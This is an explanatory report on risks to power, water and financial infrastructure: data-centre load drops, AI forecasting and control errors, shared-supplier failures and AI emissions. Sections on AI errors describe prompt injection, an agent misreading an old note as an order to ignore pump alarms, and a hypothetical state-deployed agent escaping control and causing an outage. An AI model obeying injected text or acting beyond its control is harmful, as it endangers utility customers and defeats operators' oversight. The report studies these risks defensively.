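The draft also has a gap in how it covers load reductions by customers' own equipment, which is how the demand disappeared in Virginia. One action asks planners to ensure that no firm load (demand the grid has committed to serve) is lost when relays clear a fault normally, but it excludes these reductions. For them, it asks grid companies only to work with data centres on improvements where possible.

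Texas has gone further with a ride-through rule that took effect on 1 August 2026, and a draft NERC white paper recommends it as the baseline for a standard across North America (Henry, 2026, *Large Load Risk*). When voltage dips, a data centre may reduce its demand, but it must return to more than 90% of its earlier level within two seconds of the voltage recovering. A counter that kept a building on backup power for hours would appear to break this rule. PJM's September draft has the same two-second limit, while MISO, which operates the grid across much of the Midwest, has drafted a one-second limit.

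The main weakness of these rules is their treatment of older sites. The Texas rule exempts data centres that were operating, or had permission to connect, by 14 November 2025, and many that had signed agreements by then. It also does not fully apply to dips between 50% and 80% of normal voltage until 2028. In February, an engineer at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, told a NERC (2026) conference that 5,728 MW of large loads had gone through its connection process and were already operating. Most of them probably predate the cut-off.

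PJM faces the same difficulty, because data centres that were already running caused the July event and rules for new sites alone would not have prevented it. David Souder, who directs PJM's system operations, called such events "unsustainable". PJM's *Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) would apply the new requirements to sites that grow to 50 MW or more through changes made on or after 1 November 2026, and would treat projects already under way separately. The American Public Power Association reports that PJM plans to work with existing sites on a transition.

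Federal rules will take longer. On 16 July, six days before the Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit its first binding standards for computing loads by the end of the year. These will cover connection requirements and technical data, but NERC does not expect to set minimum ride-through requirements until 2027. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November. PJM plans to develop limits in early 2027 on how fast data centres may change their demand.

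Which sites the standards cover will also depend on the size threshold. Wharton's presentation gives NERC's draft threshold as 50 MW for sites connected at 100 kilovolts or more, while POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* gives 20 MW at 60 kilovolts. With a 50 MW threshold, a hundred neighbouring sites of 40 MW each could drop 4,000 MW together, and the standards would cover none of them.

### Cost and the safety of equipment

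Data centre companies have reasons to disconnect from the grid early. Shalin Savalia, an Amazon Web Services electrical engineer writing in a personal capacity in POWER Magazine, points out that switching to batteries costs a data centre nothing, while losing a rack of servers is expensive. Riding through a dip also lets the disturbance reach further into the building, and some existing equipment cannot ride through at all. Savalia expects some sites to need only new settings, others new software from equipment makers, and others design changes that take several years.

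If the voltage fell to 60% of normal, a server that kept drawing full power would need 167% of its normal current, because power is voltage multiplied by current. That is enough to overheat or trip equipment. To prevent this, Texas and PJM let data centres reduce their demand in proportion to the voltage, which keeps the current about the same. PJM's draft also caps the current during a dip at 150% of the normal maximum and lets cooling equipment disconnect when voltage falls below 35% of normal.

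The objection is hard to weigh because Savalia gives no cost figures. The 2024 event suggests that some of the benefit could be achieved cheaply, because 84% of the lost demand left the grid at the third dip, when the counters acted. The servers were already running on batteries during each dip, so changing or removing the counters would not have exposed them to the full disturbance. The counters do serve a purpose, since repeated dips can signal a longer outage and each transfer uses some of the battery's charge. But companies acting alone have little reason to risk crashed servers, which they pay for themselves, to reduce the risk of a sudden loss of demand, which everyone on the grid shares. Savalia himself argues that they should coordinate with the grid before regulators decide the settings for them.

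A similar dispute arose over wind and solar plants, whose electronics also used to disconnect during minor faults. PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines for these plants in 2019, and mandatory standards followed.

Utilities could also make fewer or slower reclosing attempts, which would produce fewer dips, although customers might wait longer for power after a harmless fault. Savalia asks utilities to publish their reclosing practices so that data centres can choose compatible settings. Local requirements already differ. Egan and Choi report that Dominion requires large computing sites to ride through at least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, close to the pattern of July 2024. AEP, another utility in PJM's area, requires them to ride through at least two consecutive voltage disturbances. A data centre could therefore meet AEP's minimum and still disconnect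 on the third dip of an event like the one in 2024.

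## Errors by AI systems that help run infrastructure

Utilities and telecoms companies also use AI in their own operations, and its mistakes can cut off customers even when there is no attack and no power line is damaged. The danger depends partly on how many checks the AI's output goes through before it affects physical equipment.

### From forecasting to direct control

| Stage | What the AI produces | What happens before equipment responds |
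|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | An estimate of demand, weather or coming faults | Staff or other software make a plan from it |
| Advice | A recommended action | A person accepts or rejects it |
| Direct control | A command | Nothing, unless a built-in limit blocks it |

Power companies are mostly at the first two stages. *AI for the Grid*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 70% of grid operators used AI for asset management and planning, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as demand forecasting. Operators preferred to keep AI in an advisory role for critical decisions. *Market Insight*, by the analyst firm Verdantix, likewise describes real-time autonomous control as limited.

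AI advice is now reaching grid control rooms. California ISO, which coordinates grid reliability across much of the western United States, receives more than 500 requests a day to take generators out of service. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that AI agents check the next day's requests in under eight minutes each night, and human reviewers make the final decision. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the system, and reports its speed but not the share of dangerous requests it misses.

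Telecoms companies have gone further. The industry association TM Forum rates networks from level 0, fully manual, to level 5, fully autonomous. Its *Where are operators on the path to truly autonomous networks?* describes level 4 as the point where software starts to make its own decisions instead of following rules that people wrote. IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks* reports that 6% of operators are at a highly autonomous stage and forecasts that 22% will reach level 4 within three years. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports that more operators began declaring level 4 in late 2025 and early 2026. Companies often assess their own level, so these figures may be too high.

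None of these surveys covers water. Better evidence may come from New York. Regulators there voted on 17 September 2026 to make utilities report their AI use twice a year and state whether each system is generative or an older kind of machine learning (The News International, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*, 2026). The regulators' inquiry covers water as well as gas and electricity (Walton, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, 2026).

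AI already has some direct control inside individual devices. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, notes that some modern programmable logic controllers run small predictive models for jobs such as balancing loads. Large language models, which generate text and power most AI agents, are typically confined to the business network.

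### A demand forecast in an unprecedented heatwave

A forecasting model learns from past records how electricity demand changes with the weather, the hour and the season, and it can fail when conditions go beyond those records. According to *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), extreme weather makes demand hard to predict because it can abruptly change how people use electricity and because there are few past examples to learn from. In a record heatwave, for instance, buildings may stay hot all night and people may plug in extra air conditioners, so the model could underestimate demand and leave the grid short of power. The model could also overestimate demand if use levels off once every air conditioner is running, but that error would not cause a shortage.

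Planners underestimated demand even before AI was common in control rooms. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) reports that demand reached 69 gigawatts during the Texas winter storm of February 2021, compared with 67 gigawatts in planners' extreme winter case. Frozen power stations and gas equipment caused most of the shortage that followed, so a perfect demand forecast would not have prevented the blackouts.

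This example uses illustrative numbers for a grid about the size of Texas's. Hourly demand in Texas ranged from 29,360 to 85,435 MW between 2018 and 2025, according to *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026). The day before a record heatwave, a model forecasts that demand will peak at 84,000 MW, with a 90% chance that the peak will be within 2,500 MW of that. The operator schedules enough generation to meet the forecast, plus two reserves.

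| Illustrative quantity | MW |
|---|---|
| Forecast peak demand | 84,000 |
| Reserve for forecast errors | 2,500 |
| Reserve for generator failures | 1,500 |
| Total generation scheduled or on standby | 88,000 |
| Generation lost because of the heat | 1,000 |
| Generation available at the peak | 87,000 |
| Actual peak demand | 89,500 |
| **Shortfall** | **2,500** |

By mid-afternoon the operator can see that demand is above the forecast, but it is too late to start power stations that need many hours to come online. Importing power and paying large customers to use less may cover part of the gap, though neighbouring grids may have little to spare if they relied on the same model. If nothing else were available, the operator would have to disconnect about 625,000 households at a time, assuming each uses 4 kilowatts. It would probably disconnect more, because the shortfall has already used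 up the reserve kept for generator failures.

The operator might have coped with the 5,500 MW forecast error if the model had given a realistic range. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) tested a standard neural network's 90% ranges, which should contain actual demand 90% of the time. During heatwaves, they contained it only 64.7% of the time.

If errors follow a bell curve centred on the forecast, that result means they were typically about 1.8 times as large as the network's ranges implied. In the example, errors that large would raise the chance of an underestimate of at least 5,500 MW from about 1 in 7,000 to about 1 in 50. A correctly widened range would have required a forecast reserve of about 4,400 MW, reducing the shortfall to roughly 600 MW. The paper's own model widens its range automatically when the weather is unfamiliar, so this weakness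 is at least partly fixable.

### Lower costs and thinner safety margins

Extra reserve costs money on every hot day, including the many days when nobody needs it. Software designed to minimise cost will therefore cut this reserve unless its designers also assign a realistic cost to shortages.

Suppose that one more megawatt of reserve costs c dollars an hour, that a megawatt-hour of unmet demand costs V dollars, and that p is the chance of a shortage in that hour. The extra megawatt is worth buying as long as p × V is greater than c, so the cheapest plan stops adding reserve when:

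p = c ÷ V

If reserve costs $10 and unmet demand costs $10,000, the software allows a 0.1% chance of a shortage. If someone enters $1,000 for unmet demand, perhaps by counting only the utility's lost sales, the software allows a 1% chance. Shortages become ten times as likely even though the forecasts are accurate and the software works as designed.

Power lines raise a similar problem. Operators have traditionally set cautious, fixed limits on how much power each line may carry, and congestion costs the United States more than $20 billion a year, according to CSIS. AI can instead estimate a safe limit for each line from local weather. This can improve safety on hot, still days by lowering the limit. On cool, windy days the limit rises, which reduces the spare capacity that also protected against problems missing from the weather data, such as overgrown trees. In the 2003 blackout, one of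 the Ohio lines short-circuited on an overgrown tree at 44% of its rated load. CSIS does not describe any accident caused by AI-set limits, so this danger is still an inference from how such software works.

### False data and unintended instructions

Even a well-designed model gives bad advice if its data are wrong or out of date. At the 2026 conference that Khuhro describes, Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warned that stale data can lead AI agents to give invalid answers and may lead to cascading failures. Conventional software has this weakness too, but it often stops or displays an error when its data conflict, while a language model may produce a plausible wrong answer. Anderson's laboratory found that language models invent categories of grid data and sometimes ignore instructions.

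Language models can also mistake data for instructions, because they receive both as text. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding a command in a document that the model will read. An AI agent could also make this mistake without an attacker, for example by ignoring a pump's alarms because it read a months-old maintenance note with instructions for staff to ignore them during a test.

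CISA and its partners recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI system, without giving the system a permanent connection back in. This limits what a misled model can do directly, but staff may still act on its advice.

### Staff who lose the skill to take over

Human review protects customers only if reviewers can still find mistakes. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can make staff overlook safety information that the AI has missed, and can erode the skills they need to run equipment by hand. Some American water utilities needed those skills in the summer of 2026, when they switched to manual operation during the cyberattacks.

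A hypothetical calculation shows how much attentive review matters. Suppose an AI system checks 500 requests a night, 1% of which are dangerous, and detects 95% of the dangerous ones. It misses about 91 a year. Reviewers who catch 80% of those let about 18 through. If they come to trust the system and catch only 20%, they let about 73 through, even though the AI's accuracy has not changed.

False alarms can also make staff less attentive. If a fault detector checks 10,000 components a day, of which one is failing, and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones, staff receive about 100 false alarms for each real one. They may reasonably start to ignore the alarms.

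Utilities may also struggle to learn from mistakes. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. That is one person's judgement, but a utility without such records cannot easily tell whether an error came from the model, its data or the person who approved its advice.

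### An outage caused by a state's own AI agent

An AI agent could also cause an outage at a utility that never installed it. Paul Nakasone, the former NSA head, described to Axios a scenario in which a state breaks into systems critical to food or water supplies, loses control of its AI agent and accidentally triggers an outage.

Nakasone gave only this outline. For example, a state could leave an agent inside a water utility to preserve its access for a future war. The agent could then stop the equipment by changing a setting to avoid discovery or trying a command on an unfamiliar controller. This is technically plausible, since Claude permanently disabled a controller in Forescout's laboratory while trying to extend an attack. The utility's staff could not switch off an agent they did not know about. If they cut the network's outside connections, the state might lose its means of stopping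 the agent.

The victim of an accident caused by AI might mistake it for a deliberate attack and retaliate. Axios interviewed seven former officials and security experts, who tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack. Chris Inglis, the former cyber director, worried that AI could both carry out and detect attacks, and that leaders could trust its conclusions enough to respond with force. These are informed opinions, since no such case is publicly known.

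### Test platforms and official guidance

The US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory opened two platforms in 2026 for testing AI before utilities rely on it. The first, Mjölnir, lets companies upload models used in energy operations, planning and grid management, then attacks them. The results show how likely a model is to behave unsafely or reveal private data, and how it performs when something else fails, according to the department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026).

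The second platform, Stormbreaker, tests language models and agents in simulated power and control systems. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two methods. "Configuration transfer" changes one or more parts of the setup, such as the instructions or available tools, and measures the effect. "Limit discovery" makes a task steadily harder until the model fails.

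Limit discovery could help find the conditions in which a model stops being reliable, if the testers think of those conditions. The department's announcements include no results for any model. They also do not mention measuring how well staff catch a model's errors, which matters most while AI still only gives advice.

The guidance from CISA and its partners is more specific about what operators should do. It is voluntary, and its main recommendations are:

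- Check whether an established, simpler technology would do the job before choosing AI.
- Test AI away from working equipment first, and record its inputs and outputs once it is in use.
- Do not let language models make safety decisions.
- Limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved.
- Set performance limits below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.
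- Train staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate sensors or voltage readings.

Human approval works well for a maintenance schedule or a day-ahead forecast, but it is too slow for many grid emergencies. The Iberian grid collapsed 27 seconds after the first trip. The agencies acknowledge that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them. In such cases, automatic limits and a tested way to return to conventional control are more useful than human monitoring.

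### The case that AI prevents more outages than it causes

Rejecting AI would also carry risks, because older forecasts fail in extreme weather too. CSIS reports that AI can improve the demand forecasts, made hours to days ahead, that operators use to schedule reserves. It also reports that detailed AI weather models let utilities trim trees and position repair crews before a storm. Machine learning can also simulate conditions that have never occurred. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026) used it to simulate alternative versions of that summer. The simulated heatwaves were well outside the range of traditional forecasts over nearly a third of the world's land. A grid operator could use such simulations to test its reserves against heat that is missing from its demand records.

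Fault detection has similar benefits. China Mobile and other early adopters of level 4 networks report steep cuts in repair times, according to Fierce Network. Those companies have a reason to publicise their successes, and faster repairs do not prove that outages have become rarer. Still, the 2003 blackout grew while FirstEnergy's operators did not know their alarms had failed, and a separate system that detected the line failures could have given them more than an hour to act.

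Conventional protection also limits the harm from a wrong command. An interlock is a device or separate program that blocks an action when conditions are unsafe. For example, it can prevent a pump from starting against a closed valve. Interlocks, relief valves and protective relays work the same way whether a person or an AI system gave the command, provided the AI system cannot change their settings.

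This is a strong reason to doubt that one bad command would usually destroy a plant, but the argument is weaker for a whole grid. An interlock protects a particular machine, often by shutting it down, and several shutdowns can start a cascade. In 2003 the Sammis-Star relay operated as set and still helped spread the blackout. Interlocks also cannot correct a bad forecast. In the heatwave example, every command to the generators was safe. If the operator did not disconnect customers quickly enough, the remaining automatic protection would be the relays that disconnect them when the grid frequency falls.

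## Failures shared by everyone who uses the same AI and cloud suppliers

Neighbouring grids that share a flawed forecasting model can all run short of power on the same hot day. Common-cause failures like this defeat the usual protection of keeping a spare. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with developing the methods for analysing such failures, starting with a US reactor safety study in 1975.

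### The beta-factor calculation

Suppose ten operators each have a 1% chance per year of a serious failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. The beta-factor model adds one number, β, which is the share of each operator's failures that come from a cause common to all of them. For n operators that each fail with probability p:

Chance that all fail ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)ⁿ

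If β is 5%, the first term is 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 in 10,000. The second term is negligible for ten operators.

| Operators | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance that all fail if 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 5.9 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.0 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 5.0 in 10,000 |

Beyond the third operator, extra spares make almost no difference, and only a lower β or p would help. The comparison understates the risk from shared faults, because ten independent failures in one year would probably fall on different days, while a shared fault can stop everyone in the same minute.

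Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat call this the de facto model for such calculations because the international safety standard IEC 61508 includes it. It is also very crude. It assumes that the shared cause disables every component at once, according to *Beta Factor Model*, a guide from the engineering software company PTC. Real faults often hit only some users, so the model can exaggerate the damage. The 5% figure is only an illustration, though, and β could be much higher for ten operators that run their control rooms on one cloud service. AI suppliers have too short a record for anyone to estimate β well.

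### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Buying from several AI suppliers lowers β only if their models fail in different ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do so in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

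| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their makers and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A customer who compared the two models' answers to catch mistakes would have caught almost none of these shared errors.

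Random guessing is a weak comparison, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would agree on them too. If the official answer to a question is wrong, the best models will all appear to make the same mistake, which may explain part of the link with accuracy.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models with people more directly. It gave GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 forecasting questions and measured how closely their errors moved together. The average correlation was 0.77, where 1 would mean they moved together perfectly. Excluding questions whose answers the models might have seen in training, it was 0.78. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

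A standard formula shows what this does to the value of a second opinion. If n forecasters have errors of equal size, and any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. However, the human figures come from different questions, and a set of questions with many surprises would raise any group's correlation because surprising events make every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

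Both studies used models that are now old, and neither tested a task like spotting a failing transformer. They are good evidence that using models from different companies does not guarantee independent errors, but they can't be used to estimate β for a power grid.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers using the same algorithm. The usual worry is that a shared algorithm works better in normal times but much worse after an unexpected shock. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can also do harm without any shock.

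Their argument concerns hiring. Suppose two firms can each rank applicants with their own staff or buy an algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. If both buy it, the second firm to choose must take the next name on the same list, with the same mistakes. Its own staff might have noticed a good applicant whom the algorithm ranked too low. Even so, each firm may do better by buying the algorithm, whatever the other does. Both then buy it, and the average quality of the people hired can be lower than before the algorithm existed. This resembles Braess' paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down because each driver takes the route that looks fastest.

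Utilities don't compete for the same applicants, so the result does not apply to them exactly, but they have the same incentive. Each utility gains by choosing the most accurate fault detector on the market, and none of them bears the full harm when every neighbour's detector misses the same faults.

Different AI systems built from the same components, such as training data, can fail together much as copies of a single product do. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that systems trained on the same data appeared more likely to fail the same individuals. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to screen résumés and interviewed their top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each firm had selected applicants independently at random. That gap overstates the harm, because firms with good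 judgement would also agree about who was unsuitable.

Using different models need not reduce accuracy much. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks have a large number of equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. A group of utilities could in principle choose models that differ in this way, but someone would first have to measure the differences.

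### Four shared failures

AI did not cause either of the two largest recent outages at shared suppliers. It helped expose the danger in the PHP case, and it was the service customers lost in the Anthropic case.

| Case | What the victims shared | AI's role |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Security software | None in the fault |
| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | One cloud region | None in the fault |
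| Anthropic, June 2026 | Two AI models | The service that customers lost |
| PHP, October 2026 | A programming language | Helped researchers show that attackers could exploit the flaws |

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The update made the software try to read a 21st value from a list of 20, which crashed the computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines failed. These were under 1% of all Windows computers, but they included some at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

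The Amazon outage of 20 October 2025 began in Northern Virginia. According to Amazon, two copies of an automated program interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a database service. Other Amazon services that needed the database also failed. The failures caused problems for companies that had no other connection with one another, such as Snapchat and Lloyds Bank. Full recovery took about 15 hours.

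PHP runs about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers noticed several bugs in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif used AI to help develop working attacks on two flaws that were more than a decade old. The PHP Foundation released fixes on 21 October. Attackers had made their first attempts on 17 October, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026), and mass activity began soon after the release. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP. Even so, Whittaker concluded nine days later that the world had largely avoided a wave of mass website hacks.

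Slow patching leaves everyone open to the same attack, as in the PHP case, while fast patching can spread the same faulty update to everyone, as in the CrowdStrike case. AI makes this choice harder by finding more flaws that need urgent fixes. In the speech *Agents of change*, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability warned about both dangers and urged authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at many firms as more likely (Breeden, 2026).

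The clearest failure of an AI supplier followed a US government order. On 12 June 2026 the government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company disabled them for everyone. The EU's cybersecurity agency was among the European users who lost access, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Access to the general-use model returned weeks later. Few utilities let such models control equipment, which limited the harm a sudden loss could do to power or water supplies.

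A second supplier would help in such a case only if it had enough spare capacity for the extra customers. Suppose three equally large AI suppliers each run at 80% of capacity. If one stops and its customers split evenly between the other two, each would need 120% of its capacity. Current displaced from a failed power line can overload other lines in the same way, although an AI supplier can turn away or delay requests.

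### Trading models that sell together

In finance, models can cause damage collectively even when each one works as designed. Suppose ten funds each hold $10 billion of shares and follow the same rule, that the value of a fund's shares multiplied by the typical daily price movement can't exceed $100 million. When prices typically move by 1% a day, every fund is at its limit. If a shock raises that to 2%, each fund must sell half its shares, so together they sell $50 billion at once. Those sales push prices down and make them move more, so the funds have to sell more. Funds with different rules would sell at different times, and some might buy.

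Conventional risk models can also cause this kind of herding, but AI could make it worse if many funds rely on a few similar models that act within seconds. The evidence so far is mostly about how many firms use AI. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) cites Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), who said that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, but only 5% of asset managers in one survey gave AI even partial autonomy over investment recommendations or trades. Breeden said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. This limited autonomy makes a crash caused by AI herding unlikely today, though she warned that the situation could change quickly.

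Nobody has good measurements of how similar the models are. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, proposed indicators for AI adoption and the weaknesses it may create. The FSB found that regulators were still at an "early stage" in tracking these risks, as Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reported. It also found that limited data made supplier dependence and market correlations particularly hard to monitor. The Bank of England is working with two partners on simulated markets to learn which features of AI agents lead to herding.

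Dependence on the same suppliers is a separate problem from similar trading. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports on an ECB study which found that the same technology can expose banks to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks. Liz Oakes explained in a Bank of England speech that an outage could leave a firm unable to make payments or deliver collateral. The firm may then miss a margin call, which is a demand for cash to cover possible losses, and worried customers may withdraw their money.

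AI companies' borrowing also connects different parts of the financial system. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warned that AI financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and makes stress more likely to spread. Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a customer that spends the money on its chips, which makes real demand hard to judge. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's total, and that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. If investors lowered their expectations of AI revenues, lenders could lose money while cloud suppliers found it harder to borrow. The Bank did not predict a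 crash, and it found that the UK financial system had been resilient so far.

### Data centres as critical infrastructure

Payments, hospital records and government services increasingly run in data centres, so losing one can now cause the kind of harm that once required losing a power station or telephone exchange. The UK classified data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. Data centres need power from the grid, but they can also disturb it if many disconnect at once, and some of the software that utilities use runs in them.

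Data centres have also become targets in war. In March 2026, during the conflict in the Middle East, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. Cloud companies spread each region's computing over several separate sites so that a fire or power cut at one does not stop the service. This protects the service if sites fail independently, but an attacker can choose to hit several on the same day. Keeping copies of data in another country would help, although some laws require banks and public bodies to store data at home.

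### Are a few large suppliers safer than many small ones?

Relying on a few large suppliers has advantages. A large cloud company can afford round-the-clock security staff and can fix a flaw once for all its customers. A small, poorly protected water utility could easily become safer by moving its office systems to a good supplier.

Whether sharing a supplier makes society safer depends on how harm grows with the number of simultaneous failures. In a hypothetical case, ten operators can either run their own systems, each with a 5% chance of failing per year, or share a supplier with a 1% chance.

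| | Ten separate systems | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Expected operator failures per year | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance that all ten fail together | About 10⁻¹³ | 1% |
| Expected harm if it grows with the square of the number that fail | 0.73 | 1.0 |

If ten simultaneous failures do ten times the harm of one, the shared supplier is five times better. If they do a hundred times the harm, because neighbours cannot help and repair crews run out, the separate systems are slightly better. Office email is probably close to the first case and grid control closer to the second, so a utility could sensibly buy email from a large supplier and keep grid control independent.

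The argument for large suppliers also assumes that widely used products have well-funded owners, but PHP did not have one. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small team of maintainers had known about the bug since 2024.

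## AI's direct effect on the climate: electricity and emissions

Carbon dioxide from the power stations that supply AI keeps warming the planet for centuries, but the amounts are small so far. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimated that electricity for data centres caused about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). That was 0.4% of the world total of 41.6 billion tonnes, and it included emissions from data centres that do no AI work.

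### From chip factory to scrap

The basic calculation is:

Emissions = (electricity used × carbon intensity) + emissions from making the equipment

Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, took about 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to estimates in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an assessment for the German Informatics Society. These figures imply emissions of 0.43 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

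Processing the silicon for a chip takes more than 1,000 steps and a lot of electricity, and some of the gases that etch the circuits trap far more heat per tonne than carbon dioxide. Google calculated that making and transporting one of its AI chips causes emissions equivalent to 208 to 585 kilograms of carbon dioxide, depending on the model. Making a 2024 model caused 1.8 times the emissions of making a 2020 model, mainly because newer chips need more memory. No independent auditor checked these figures, but few other chip makers have published anything comparable.

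Electricity usually accounts for more of AI's emissions than hardware manufacturing does. Hardware accounted for 11% of the emissions from Mistral Large 2, a French language model, and 22% of those from developing BLOOM, an open research model. Manufacturing's share grows as the power supply gets cleaner. Suppose making a chip emits 585 kilograms, and the chip and its cooling draw 500 watts for six years, or about 26,000 kWh. If the power supply emits 0.4 kilograms per kWh, the electricity emits 10.5 tonnes and manufacturing is about 5% of the total. At 0.04 kilograms per kWh, manufacturing is 36% of the total.

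Disposing of AI hardware is more a problem of toxic waste and lost metals than of climate change. Schön and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI could add 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of electronic waste between 2020 and 2030. The world discards about 62 million tonnes of electronics a year and formally recycles less than a quarter of it. Some data centre operators destroy old servers to protect the data on them, which prevents anyone from reusing the parts.

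### Average, marginal and market-based emissions

Average intensity is a grid's total emissions divided by its total generation. Marginal intensity is the extra emissions from one more unit of demand. If a grid gets 60% of its electricity from wind, solar and nuclear power and 40% from gas plants that emit 400 grams per kWh, its average intensity is 160 grams per kWh. If a new data centre on that grid uses a terawatt-hour (TWh, a billion kWh) a year, its annual emissions calculated from average intensity are 160,000 tonnes. But wind farms and reactors usually produce all they can already, so the gas plants would probably supply the extra power, and emissions would rise by 400,000 tonnes.

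Average intensity works for dividing existing emissions among customers, but marginal intensity is better for deciding whether to build something new. Marginal intensity is harder to measure because it changes by the hour, and over several years it depends on which power stations companies build in response to the new demand. It can be below the average, for example on a coal-heavy grid where gas plants meet any increase in demand.

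World figures suggest that, for now, each extra unit of electricity used by data centres probably causes more emissions than the average unit of electricity. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewable output will grow by about 1,000 TWh a year through 2030, while total demand grows by about 1,100 TWh a year. If data centres used less electricity, much of that renewable power could replace coal and gas.

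Companies often report a third, market-based figure, which uses the carbon intensity of the electricity a company has contracted to buy, regardless of what the local grid supplies. If the data centre in the example buys certificates for a terawatt-hour from a distant wind farm, its market-based emissions from electricity are zero, even though nearby gas plants still burn fuel to run it on calm nights.

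Buying renewable electricity helps the climate if it leads to generation that would not otherwise have been built. A certificate from an old hydroelectric dam changes little, but a long-term contract can persuade a bank to finance a new wind farm. Data centre companies have signed long-term renewable contracts equivalent to almost half of the industry's electricity use, according to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). These contracts support clean power, but they do not mean that renewables supply half of data centres' electricity hour by hour.

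### The IEA's projections and AI's share

Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while global electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The table combines the IEA's main projection from April 2026 with its figures for world electricity use, taken from Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*.

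| | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
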